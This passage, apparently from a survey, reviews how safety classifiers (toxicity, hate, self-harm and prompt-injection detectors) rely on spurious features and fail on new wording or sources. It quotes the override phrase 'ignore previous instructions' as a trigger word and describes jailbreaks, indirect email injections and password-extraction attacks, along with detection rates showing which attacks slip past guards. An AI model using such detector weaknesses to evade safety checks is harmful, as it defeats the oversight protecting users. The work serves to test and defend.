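Later work has found the same clues with newer models. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025), a small encoder trained on SNLI hypotheses alone reached 61.6%, compared with 89.4% with both sentences. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the main signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model.

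Language models also leave clues when they write the examples. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one language model's sentences worked much better on another model's sentences than on human ones, which suggests that different models leave similar clues. If a developer asks a language model to write harmful prompts for a training set, those prompts will probably contain similar clues too.

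### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts that involve both sentences. They suspected that classifiers answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise, copies an unbroken stretch of it, or copies a complete grammatical unit from it. These rules usually work, but they fail on pairs such as "The customer thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the customer", which have the same words but different meanings. McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS with many such pairs. Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which was then one of the best, did very poorly on it.

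When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the test in 2026, an ordinarily trained BERT scored about 52% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. They raised the score to 64% with product of experts, a remedy that reduces the influence of training examples that a model using only the spurious features already gets right. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.3 points on the ordinary MultiNLI test and 4.1 points on HANS, so a developer could not have used the ordinary test to choose which run to deploy.

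### Identity terms in toxicity data

Words for groups of people can become spurious features in moderation data because abusers often use them. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If toxic comments made up 9.6% of the training data, as they did in the test set, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. An ordinary test set would have the same imbalance, so relying on the word would improve the test score.

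Dixon and colleagues measured the problem by putting identity terms into toxic and harmless sentence templates, which produced 77,000 test examples. They then added 4,620 sentences from Wikipedia articles, all presumed harmless, to the training data so that examples containing each affected term were toxic no more often than average. They also matched the additions by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. AUC on the templates rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while AUC on ordinary comments barely changed (0.960 to 0.959). Adding the same number of random Wikipedia sentences lowered the template AUC to 0.946, so the gain came from the choice of sentences. The gain was small, and the method works only for terms that someone has listed.

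The imbalance can come from the mix of people who use a site, the annotators' prejudices, or the way developers choose which comments to label, as *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan et al., 2019) notes. The developers' choice of comments can make a whole topic a spurious feature even if every label is correct, as in the example of late deliveries.

### CivilComments

The standard test for this problem is CivilComments, which Koh and colleagues adapted for *WILDS*. The dataset contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. Annotators marked each comment as toxic or not and recorded whether it mentioned any of eight identities. Combining the eight identities with the two labels gives 16 overlapping groups. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

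Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small encoder, on the training portion. Its average accuracy was 92.2%, and its worst-group accuracy was 56.0%. Much of this 36-point gap arose because most comments are not toxic and the classifier missed many toxic comments whatever their subject, although researchers often cite the gap as the effect of identity terms. When Koh and colleagues rebalanced the training data so that toxic and harmless comments counted equally, without using the identities, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2% and average accuracy fell to 89.8%.

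The effect of identity terms is easier to see after this kind of rebalancing. The table, calculated from the published accuracies and group sizes, gives the results for a classifier trained to do equally well on toxic and harmless comments.

| Identity mentioned | Share of these comments that are toxic | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 32% | 28% | 80% |
| White | 28% | 27% | 79% |
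| LGBTQ | 27% | 24% | 74% |
| Muslim | 23% | 19% | 72% |
| Male | 15% | 12% | 75% |
| Other religions | 15% | 13% | 72% |
| Female | 14% | 10% | 74% |
| Christian | 9% | 7% | 69% |

The false-positive rate rises almost in step with the share of toxic comments. A harmless comment that mentions Black people is nearly four times as likely to be flagged as toxic as one that mentions Christians. A classifier that had learned to treat the identity as evidence of toxicity would produce this pattern. But harmless comments on heated subjects may be closer to the borderline, and Koh and colleagues note that annotators may disagree more often about some identities. They couldn't separate these explanations because the groups were too small to train a good classifier on each alone.

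### Group DRO

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which lets a model neglect small groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimise the loss on the worst group, a method called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. The developer divides the training data into groups, usually one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

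min over θ of max over g of (average loss on group g).

The toy case has four groups, made up of harmful and harmless messages with and without the trigger word. A classifier trained the ordinary way misclassifies every harmful message without the word, a group that makes up 2.5% of the data. Group DRO would give the word a weight of zero, because any other weight would worsen performance on some group. Accuracy would be 80% in every group, so average accuracy on the training distribution would fall from 95% to 80%.

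Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO fails if the network can memorise its training data. In their MultiNLI experiments, the groups combined the three labels with the presence or absence of negation words. The smallest group, entailment with negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. Both ordinary training and group DRO reached about 99% training accuracy even on the worst group, so group DRO had almost nothing left to improve, and worst-group test accuracy was about 66% either way. With early stopping, ordinary training still gave 66.0%, while group DRO gave 77.7% and lost only 1.4 points of average accuracy.

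Koh and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 70.0% on CivilComments with group DRO, using groups based on the label and on mentions of Black people, but this was only 0.8 points higher than with label balancing. Group DRO gave no improvement on the other nine datasets in *WILDS*, most of which test on sources absent from training. Group DRO can protect only groups that the developer has defined and that have examples in the training data.

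### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether a network that relies on a spurious feature has failed to learn the valid one. They used images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In one version, all the waterbirds in training were on water and all the landbirds on land. The trained network scored 38.4% on its worst group when the test pictures mixed birds and backgrounds, but 94% when the background was plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

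The last layer of such a network is a logistic regression on features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues replace only this layer, training a new one on a small set in which every group is equally common. The spurious feature no longer predicts the label in that set, so the new layer gives it little weight. For the toy classifier, which has only a last layer, this would set the word's weight to zero. Retraining takes minutes on a single processor.

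The table compares the methods using BERT, with the figures that Kirichenko and colleagues report.

| Training method | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining only the last layer can't restore information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes lose valid features before the last layer. When they retrained the classifier on features selected from all the layers, worst-group accuracy improved on several benchmarks. Ravuru and Srivastava, who built their balanced sets differently, found that retraining BERT's last layer lowered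 accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.4 points without making the model more robust.

Last-layer retraining needs less group information than group DRO because only the small balanced set needs group labels. The main training data can even lack the rare groups, as the bird experiment shows. But somebody still has to know that the background matters and find pictures in which it is misleading. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods in this field have the same requirement, since even those that train without group labels use them to choose their settings.

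### Finding spurious features automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava tried to remove this requirement. In their system, a language model reads training examples without labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The system uses statistical tests to select the patterns that predict a label in two separate samples, then uses the rewriting check described earlier to keep only those the classifier relies on. The remaining programs sort the training data into groups for last-layer retraining or another remedy.

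On CivilComments, the system found patterns for six of the eight identities without seeing the identity labels, missing only "male" and "female". A simpler search for the ten words most associated with toxicity found only insults. Retraining BERT's last layer with the discovered groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained with hand-labelled groups.

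Under product-of-experts training, the discovered patterns led to fewer false alarms than the simple word list for each of the eight identities, but also to more missed toxic comments. That may be a bad trade for safety triage, since a missed message usually gets no further check. The system can also find only patterns that a short program can test for, which excludes topic and style, and it needs training examples in which the pattern appears without its usual label.

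### Whether better pretraining helps

Pretraining, in which a language model learns from large amounts of general text, might teach it enough about language that it doesn't need crude cues. Ravuru and Srivastava compared BERT with RoBERTa, an encoder of similar size with more thorough pretraining. After ordinary training, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS and BERT scored 52%. RoBERTa also ignored three patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used.

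On CivilComments the order reversed, with worst-group accuracy of 55.7% for RoBERTa and 59.0% for BERT. Both models relied on all ten patterns that the system had found. One possible reason is that a model can learn from general text that word order matters, but not to separate the names of groups from the abuse that often accompanies them.

Since the two encoders are about the same size, comparing them does not test the effect of scale. Larger models also seem vulnerable. Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie* that probes on language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters perform much worse on datasets left out of training, partly because they learn to recognise the dataset a prompt came from.

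## Failures when the wording changes

When the wording changes, a classifier that relies on particular words may flag harmless text that contains them or pass harmful text that lacks them. Developers have to test for both errors, because reducing one can increase the other.

### Harmless sentences with trigger words

A programmer may ask an AI assistant whether it is safe to ignore a warning. "Ignore" is also common in prompt injections, as in "ignore previous instructions". *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduces a test set, NotInject, to measure how often detectors mistake such harmless sentences for attacks.

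Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and a collection of ordinary requests, then picked out the words that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, discarded words with no particular link to attacks, and three people with security expertise rated the rest. GPT-4o-mini then used the resulting 113 trigger words to write 339 harmless sentences, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu checked the sentences by hand.

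The table shows the share of text that each detector flagged. The last two columns come from other test sets.

| Detector | One trigger word | Two | Three | Other harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 97% |
| Fmops | 95% | 95% | 94% | 65% | 93% |
| Deepset | 95% | 93% | 96% | 66% | 91% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 24% | 52% | 54% | 14% | 49% |
| LakeraGuard | 10% | 7% | 20% | 9% | 53% |
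| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 14% | 21% | 9% | 79% |

ProtectAI v2 shows the clearest reliance on trigger words. It flagged more than half of the harmless sentences with two or three trigger words, but only 14% of other harmless prompts. PromptGuard, Fmops and Deepset also flagged about two-thirds or more of the other harmless prompts, so trigger words explain only part of their false alarms. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost none of the sentences in NotInject, which are all harmless, but it also missed 72% of the attacks.

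The three sets of sentences also differ in topic. Everyday questions make up 58 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. Some of the increase in false alarms may therefore come from the change in topic.

### Retraining on harmless sentences

Li and Liu also trained their own detector, InjecGuard, by fine-tuning a DeBERTa encoder on about 77,000 examples. They then gave it every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate 1,000 harmless sentences containing these tokens, then retrained the model from scratch with the sentences added to its training data.

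False alarms on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and recall on attacks rose from 76% to 77%. Increasing the number of added sentences from 500 to 2,000 lowered false alarms from 25% to 7%, but it also lowered recall from 81% to 71%. Beyond a certain point, further reductions in false alarms therefore reduced recall, although Li and Liu describe the method as working "for free".

The gain may also be partly specific to the test. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the retraining sentences and NotInject, so the detector may have learned to recognise that model's harmless sentences.

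In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) put NotInject's trigger words into harmless requests to assistants for six subjects, including travel, films and Python code. ProtectAI v2 flagged 27% to 82% of these requests, depending on the subject. InjecGuard flagged at least 98% in five of the six, which suggests that its retraining failed.

However, InjecGuard also missed at least 98% of the attacks in those five subjects, so it got nearly everything wrong. Fmops, which had flagged almost everything in Li and Liu's tests, flagged nothing in these. One possible explanation is that the experimenters misread some of the models' output labels, so these results are weak evidence against InjecGuard.

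### Newer guard models

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) used NotInject to test more recent guard models, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. Most guard models predict a label from the text. LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then compares the two estimates. Every word therefore counts towards the decision, which should reduce the influence of any single word.

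The table gives the percentage of NotInject sentences that each model flagged, with the number out of 113 in brackets. The last column covers PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. This column gives a range where Lek and colleagues tested several sizes of a model.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
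| Granite Guardian | 1.77% (2) | 5.31% (6) | 10.62% (12) | 27–72% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% (0) | 0.88% (1) | 3.54% (4) | 20–32% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% (1) | 0.88% (1) | 2.65% (3) | 23% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 2.65% (3) | 7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 1.77% (2) | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0.88% (1) | 5% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 2–10% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 12% |

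Granite Guardian's rise from two sentences to twelve is probably not chance. The other models' increases, of at most four sentences, could be.

These rates are far below those of most detectors from 2024, but they don't show that injection detectors have improved, because the newer models are general safety guards. They are trained to find content such as violence and hate speech, so "kill" is a more alarming word in that setting than "ignore". On PHTest, several of the same models flagged a fifth or more of the harmless prompts. The largest ShieldGemma flagged only 2%, but it was also poor at finding harmful text, with an average F1 of 0.36 on six other test sets.

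### Inside a word-count model

A word-count model is the easiest kind of classifier to inspect, because anyone can read its weights directly. Shire and Kim listed the weights that push their model's score towards "attack". The largest belong to common words such as "and", "the" and "you". Below them comes a group related to security and instructions:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| tool | 5.88 |
| internal | 5.83 |
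| disregard | 5.18 |
| system | 5.11 |
| guidelines | 5.03 |
| directives | 4.86 |
| instructions | 4.53 |
| hidden | 4.06 |

In one harmless message, a user asks for help writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives an AI assistant. The prompt is for a legal research tool and should help it resist attempts to hijack its role. The model scores this message 0.850. The words "system" and "tool" have some of the largest weights on the list, and the model cannot represent the user's intent to prevent an attack.

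A message's score also depends on words other than those listed. Another harmless question contains "disregard" as well as "system" and "tool", yet it scores lower, at 0.717.

Shire and Kim caution that the weights explain only the word-count model. They could not inspect their two fine-tuned encoders in the same way, and they hypothesize that the encoders rely on similar cues.

The encoders' errors are at least consistent with it. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts about topics such as security and system prompts from public datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the word-count model and DistilBERT each flagged 46% of them. DeBERTa flagged 31%, compared with 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. Raising DeBERTa's threshold could have reduced its false-positive rate on these prompts to 23% at best while keeping an F1 of 0.95 on the ordinary test set.

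Phrasing mattered as well as vocabulary. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the prompts that contained instruction-like phrases such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 25% of those without them. Larger guard models may have a similar weakness. Lek and colleagues found that moving the phrase "credit card details" within a request could reverse a guard model's decision.

Shire and Kim then retrained both encoders with 419 hard negatives, which are harmless messages that closely resemble harmful ones. The table shows the false-positive rates before and after retraining, on the public prompts and on 600 harmless prompts the researchers wrote for the test.

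| Model | Researchers' prompts, before | After | Public prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

Retraining nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written in the same style as the added examples, but it did little to reduce them on the public prompts. Varying the number of hard negatives from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference. These results strengthen the doubt about InjecGuard's gain on NotInject. Hard negatives taken from real traffic might work better, but Shire and Kim did not test them.

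### Hate speech without the usual words

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases, grouped into 29 functional tests that each check one ability. Eighteen of the tests contain different expressions of hate, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" in contrast to "I hate immigrants". The researchers chose the tests after reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate.

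They tried the cases on two commercial products and on two BERT models they had trained on datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. The table shows the share of cases that the BERT models and Google's Perspective flagged in nine of the tests.

| Test | Hateful? | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | Yes | 89% | 91% | 99% |
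| Implied contempt ("belong in a zoo") | Yes | 71% | 61% | 85% |
| Slurs used as insults | Yes | 60% | 41% | 66% |
| Hateful words with missing letters | Yes | 59% | 48% | 74% |
| Positive statements about a group | No | 78% | 47% | 46% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | No | 79% | 41% | 16% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | No | 87% | 88% | 96% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group | No | 60% | 67% | 72% |
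| Swearing without hate | No | 1% | 0% | 2% |

The first BERT model flagged 89% of open statements of hatred and 78% of positive statements about the same groups, so it seems to have responded mostly to the group's name. All three models missed more hate when it was only implied. They almost never flagged harmless swearing, so they were not simply matching alarming words. SiftNinja, the second commercial product, caught only 9% of the hateful cases.

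Some groups received less protection than others. Röttger and colleagues compared sentences that were identical except for the group named. The first BERT model classified 35% of the sentences about women correctly, and between 69% and 74% of those about each of the other six groups. The second did worst on sentences about disabled people, classifying 37% correctly. Perspective scored about 80% for every group. The two BERT models have the same architecture, so the differences probably come from their training data.

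These models date from 2020 and 2021, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products. The tests are still useful for finding weaknesses, but Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks the particular weakness it targets. The test cases are also short, artificial sentences, so a good score doesn't guarantee good performance on real messages.

### Dialect in the labels and in the model

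A classifier may treat a dialect unfairly because its training labels are biased, because it adds errors of its own, or both. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for both problems in the two Twitter datasets used to train the BERT models. They studied African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them, and used a word-based model to estimate which tweets were written in it.

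In the smaller dataset, the estimated probability that a tweet was in the dialect correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". That correlation alone doesn't prove that the annotators were biased, because the dataset's creators had started their search with terms from a hate speech database, which could have brought in a particularly offensive sample of tweets in the dialect.

Sap and colleagues found stronger evidence in an experiment where separate groups of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in the dialect could offend somebody. The figure fell to 33.1% when workers saw which dialect a tweet was probably in, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. The labels therefore depended partly on what the workers knew about the author. But three-quarters of the workers were white, and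 some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its decisions with the existing labels. The one trained on the smaller dataset flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94.3%, compared with 87.5%). This was possible only because annotators had labelled at least 88% of the tweets in African American English offensive, so errors on the inoffensive ones had little effect on overall accuracy.

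The classifier also labelled tweets in the dialect offensive about twice as often in a separate collection of 56 million tweets. Those tweets have no offensiveness labels, so the difference is evidence of bias only if tweets in the two dialects are equally offensive on average, as Sap and colleagues explicitly assume. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

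The two problems need different fixes. If the labels are sound, a developer can add more harmless examples in the dialect. If the labels are biased, people who understand the dialect need to relabel the data, including the test set. Otherwise, when the classifier flags a harmless tweet that an annotator wrongly labeled as harmful, the error will count as a correct prediction.

### Slang and indirect signs of self-harm

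People who are thinking about suicide or self-harm often don't say so directly. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) distinguishes explicit statements from implicit ones such as "The world would be better off without me". It defines a classifier's robustness gap as the difference in recall and F1 between the two kinds.

Slang makes the problem harder because it changes quickly and varies by place. For *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) consulted ten mental-health experts in Singapore, who pointed to new expressions among young people, such as "barcode" for scars from self-harm. A classifier trained on older or foreign data would probably treat "barcode" as an ordinary shopping term. Adding the word to a list of risk terms would cause false alarms whenever someone meant a real barcode.

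Tan and colleagues built a set of 10,003 prompts that express distress indirectly, but they used it to grade chatbots' replies, so it doesn't yet show how many such messages a small classifier would miss. The correct labels are also uncertain. When six practitioners labelled the same 30 cases for intent, purpose and best response, any two from the same profession agreed on only about half of their combined labels.

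*Beyond Simulations* (2026) instructs annotators to count "Sometimes I wish I wouldn't wake up" as suicidal ideation only if other indirect signs accompany it, and to consider how the signs add up. A classifier that reads one message at a time can't apply this rule, just as it can't recognize abuse that is spread over several lines of game chat.

Much larger models also have trouble with indirect signs. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a simulated user who put bills on automatic payment, wrote down passwords and left documents for a niece. Chatbots praised this as responsible planning and missed the possible preparation for suicide. Their replies improved the situation in 68% of the depression scenarios but only 31% of the homicide scenarios. The study suggests the gap arose because the depression scenarios named symptoms openly, but the two kinds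 of scenario also differ in other ways.

Developers need new tests as well as new training data for languages other than English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapts the HateCheck tests to ten languages. It leaves out the tests on reclaimed slurs and on harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. It also changes the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. Translating an English test set would therefore produce some cases that make no sense in the new language, and would miss any coded expressions that exist only in that language.

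## Failures when the source or format of the text changes

A classifier can fail on text from a new source even when its task stays the same. HateCheck gave an early sign of this in hate-speech detection by showing that two BERT models trained on different collections of tweets had different weaknesses. The format can also change, for example when a classifier trained on short questions is given a request inside a large body of code.

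### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In a leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test, a developer trains a classifier on all the datasets but one and tests it on the one left out. Holding out whole sources was already an established practice in machine learning, but according to Fomin, developers of detectors for attacks on AI systems had not adopted it.

Fomin collected 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), attempts to extract a password, and indirect injections, which hide instructions in something an AI system processes, such as an email. The harmless prompts include general questions and business emails from the energy company Enron. For the LODO tests, Fomin merged a small password dataset into a larger one with the same format, leaving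 17 datasets.

The main classifier was a logistic regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the user's message. Its AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, splits the mixture into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUC fell to 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, which tests on a dataset excluded from training. The chance that a random harmless prompt scores above a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

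The other three models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Across all four, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points, yet every AUC in cross-validation was above 0.99. A developer who looked only at cross-validation could not have told which probe would perform best on a new source.

Part of the drop may come from how the LODO figure combines results. It pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, so a classifier that gives all its prompts low scores reduces the pooled AUC even if it ranks those prompts correctly. An operator using a single threshold would still have a problem, because the best threshold for an individual dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

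Six of the datasets come with their own test sets. For these, Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on new prompts from a source used in training with its accuracy on prompts from a source left out of training.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, training includes the source | Accuracy, training excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction, all malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
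| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Business emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The gaps run from 1 to 25 points. The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so the smallest gaps mean little.

Mosscap contains only attacks and Enron only harmless emails, so their accuracies translate directly into error rates. The share of attacks missed on Mosscap rose from 0.5% to 20.6%, and the false-positive rate on Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. An operator who tested this probe only on familiar sources and then connected it to an email assistant might have seen it flag about one in six harmless emails.

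Detection rates varied widely even for the same type of attack. The probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, which puts malicious instructions in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks and a probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Using a larger model didn't reliably help. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a probe on the last layer caught 65% of the InjecAgent attacks, and one on a middle layer caught 29%.

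Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation can still overestimate accuracy on new data if a dataset similar to the held-out one stays in training. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%.

### Recall on new sources at a low false-positive rate

An AUC of 0.912 is a poor guide to how the probe performs at the strict thresholds that busy services need. Fomin compared the probe with two guard models from Meta, each time setting the probe's threshold to match the guard model's false-positive rate on the harmless datasets. The table shows the recall for each type of attack.

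| Classifier | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97% | 29% | 27% | 15% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 64% | 56% | 60% | 54% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 37% | 49% | 37% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 46% | 20% | 21% | 12% |

At a false-positive rate of 3%, the probe beat Llama Guard on everything except harmful requests, which Llama Guard was built to find. At 0.4%, the probe missed most attacks of every type, and PromptGuard beat it on everything except harmful requests. The probe was tested only on datasets it had not trained on. Llama Guard and PromptGuard may have trained on some of these datasets, so the comparison could favour the guard models.

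Two detectors built for prompt injection did no better overall. ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of the indirect injections. Deepset's detector caught nearly all of them, but it also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

Asking a language model to judge the prompts was an unreliable alternative. Llama-3.1-8B caught between 11% and 93% of the indirect injections, depending on which of four sets of instructions it received. With the instructions that produced the 93% rate, which cast the model as a security analyst, it also flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

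### Learning where a text came from

Of the 17 datasets, 11 contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. For example, every Mosscap attack follows the same system prompt, which instructs the assistant to protect a secret password. A classifier could label all of these attacks correctly by recognising that system prompt, without learning how people try to extract passwords. A random split puts the system prompt in both the training and test data, so this shortcut also works on the test set. When LODO holds out Mosscap, the classifier can't learn the shortcut because the system prompt is absent from the training data.

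The email format may have caused the opposite error, a 17.4% false-positive rate on Enron. When Enron was left out of training, many of the remaining emails carried attacks, because the LLMail dataset consists entirely of injections sent by email. The classifier may have learned to associate the email format with attacks, and so flagged harmless business emails. Fomin did not test this explanation.

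To see how recognisable the datasets are, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% of the time using the model's raw activations, while random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much longer list of features, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single concept. This one has 131,072 features, of which only about 47 are active for a typical token.

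As with the film and Yelp reviews, datasets that are easy to tell apart need not cause errors, so this result does not prove that the safety probe relies on the differences. Fomin therefore looked at how the probe's weights change when a dataset is missing. Let w_j be the weight of feature j after training on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight after training without dataset i. The feature's retention is

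r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j ).

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. If a weight of 2.0 drops to 0.06 without one dataset, the retention is 0.03, and nearly all of the feature's apparent value came from that dataset. One real feature lost 97% of its weight when Jayavibhav was missing, even though it was active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones.

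Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts separated malicious from harmless prompts well in the full data, so simply comparing how often they appear in each class would not have exposed them.

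A feature can have low retention without being spurious. If nearly all the password-extraction attacks come from one dataset, a feature that correctly detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is missing. Six of the Llama shortcuts depended on Mosscap, and some of them could be valid features like this.

### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last one in the table on Gemma-3-27B.

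| Remedy | Change in overall LODO result, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise activations from which a second classifier can identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give every dataset equal total weight | −1.0 |
| Give smaller datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | −0.1 to 0 |
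| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

Even the best of these remedies recovered less than a point. The tuning was not exhaustive, and Fomin acknowledges that the first might work with better settings.

Deleting the dataset directions lowered the result by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions changed it by just 0.02. If the dataset directions had carried only information about the source, deleting them should have helped or done nothing, so the loss suggests that they also help to identify attacks. The effects on individual datasets were large and went both ways, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

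The composition of the data may limit any remedy of this kind. Mosscap has no harmless prompts to reweight, so somebody would have to write or collect some that follow its system prompt.

### Whether the shortcuts cause the gap

When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier, its average AUC on the datasets with both classes barely changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

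Fomin interprets this result to mean that other features compensate. Many of the 131,072 features probably carry similar information about the source, so removing 14 may not change much. But we would also expect this result if the shortcuts had little to do with the failures. A probe may do badly on a new dataset because its training data had no attacks of that type, or because the dataset's creators defined attacks differently.

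Single-class datasets don't fully explain the accuracy gap either. When Fomin restricted the analysis to five datasets with a reasonable mix of malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower under LODO than in cross-validation.

### Harmful requests inside very long prompts

A change of format can lower a classifier's performance more than a change of source. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a fine-tuned encoder that labelled AI reasoning as safe or unsafe in a shared task at the PAN 2026 workshop. Its F1, averaged over the two classes, fell from 0.834 in validation to 0.448 in the test. The test texts were far shorter than the training texts and were in more than 15 languages instead of one, so it is hard to tell which change caused the drop.

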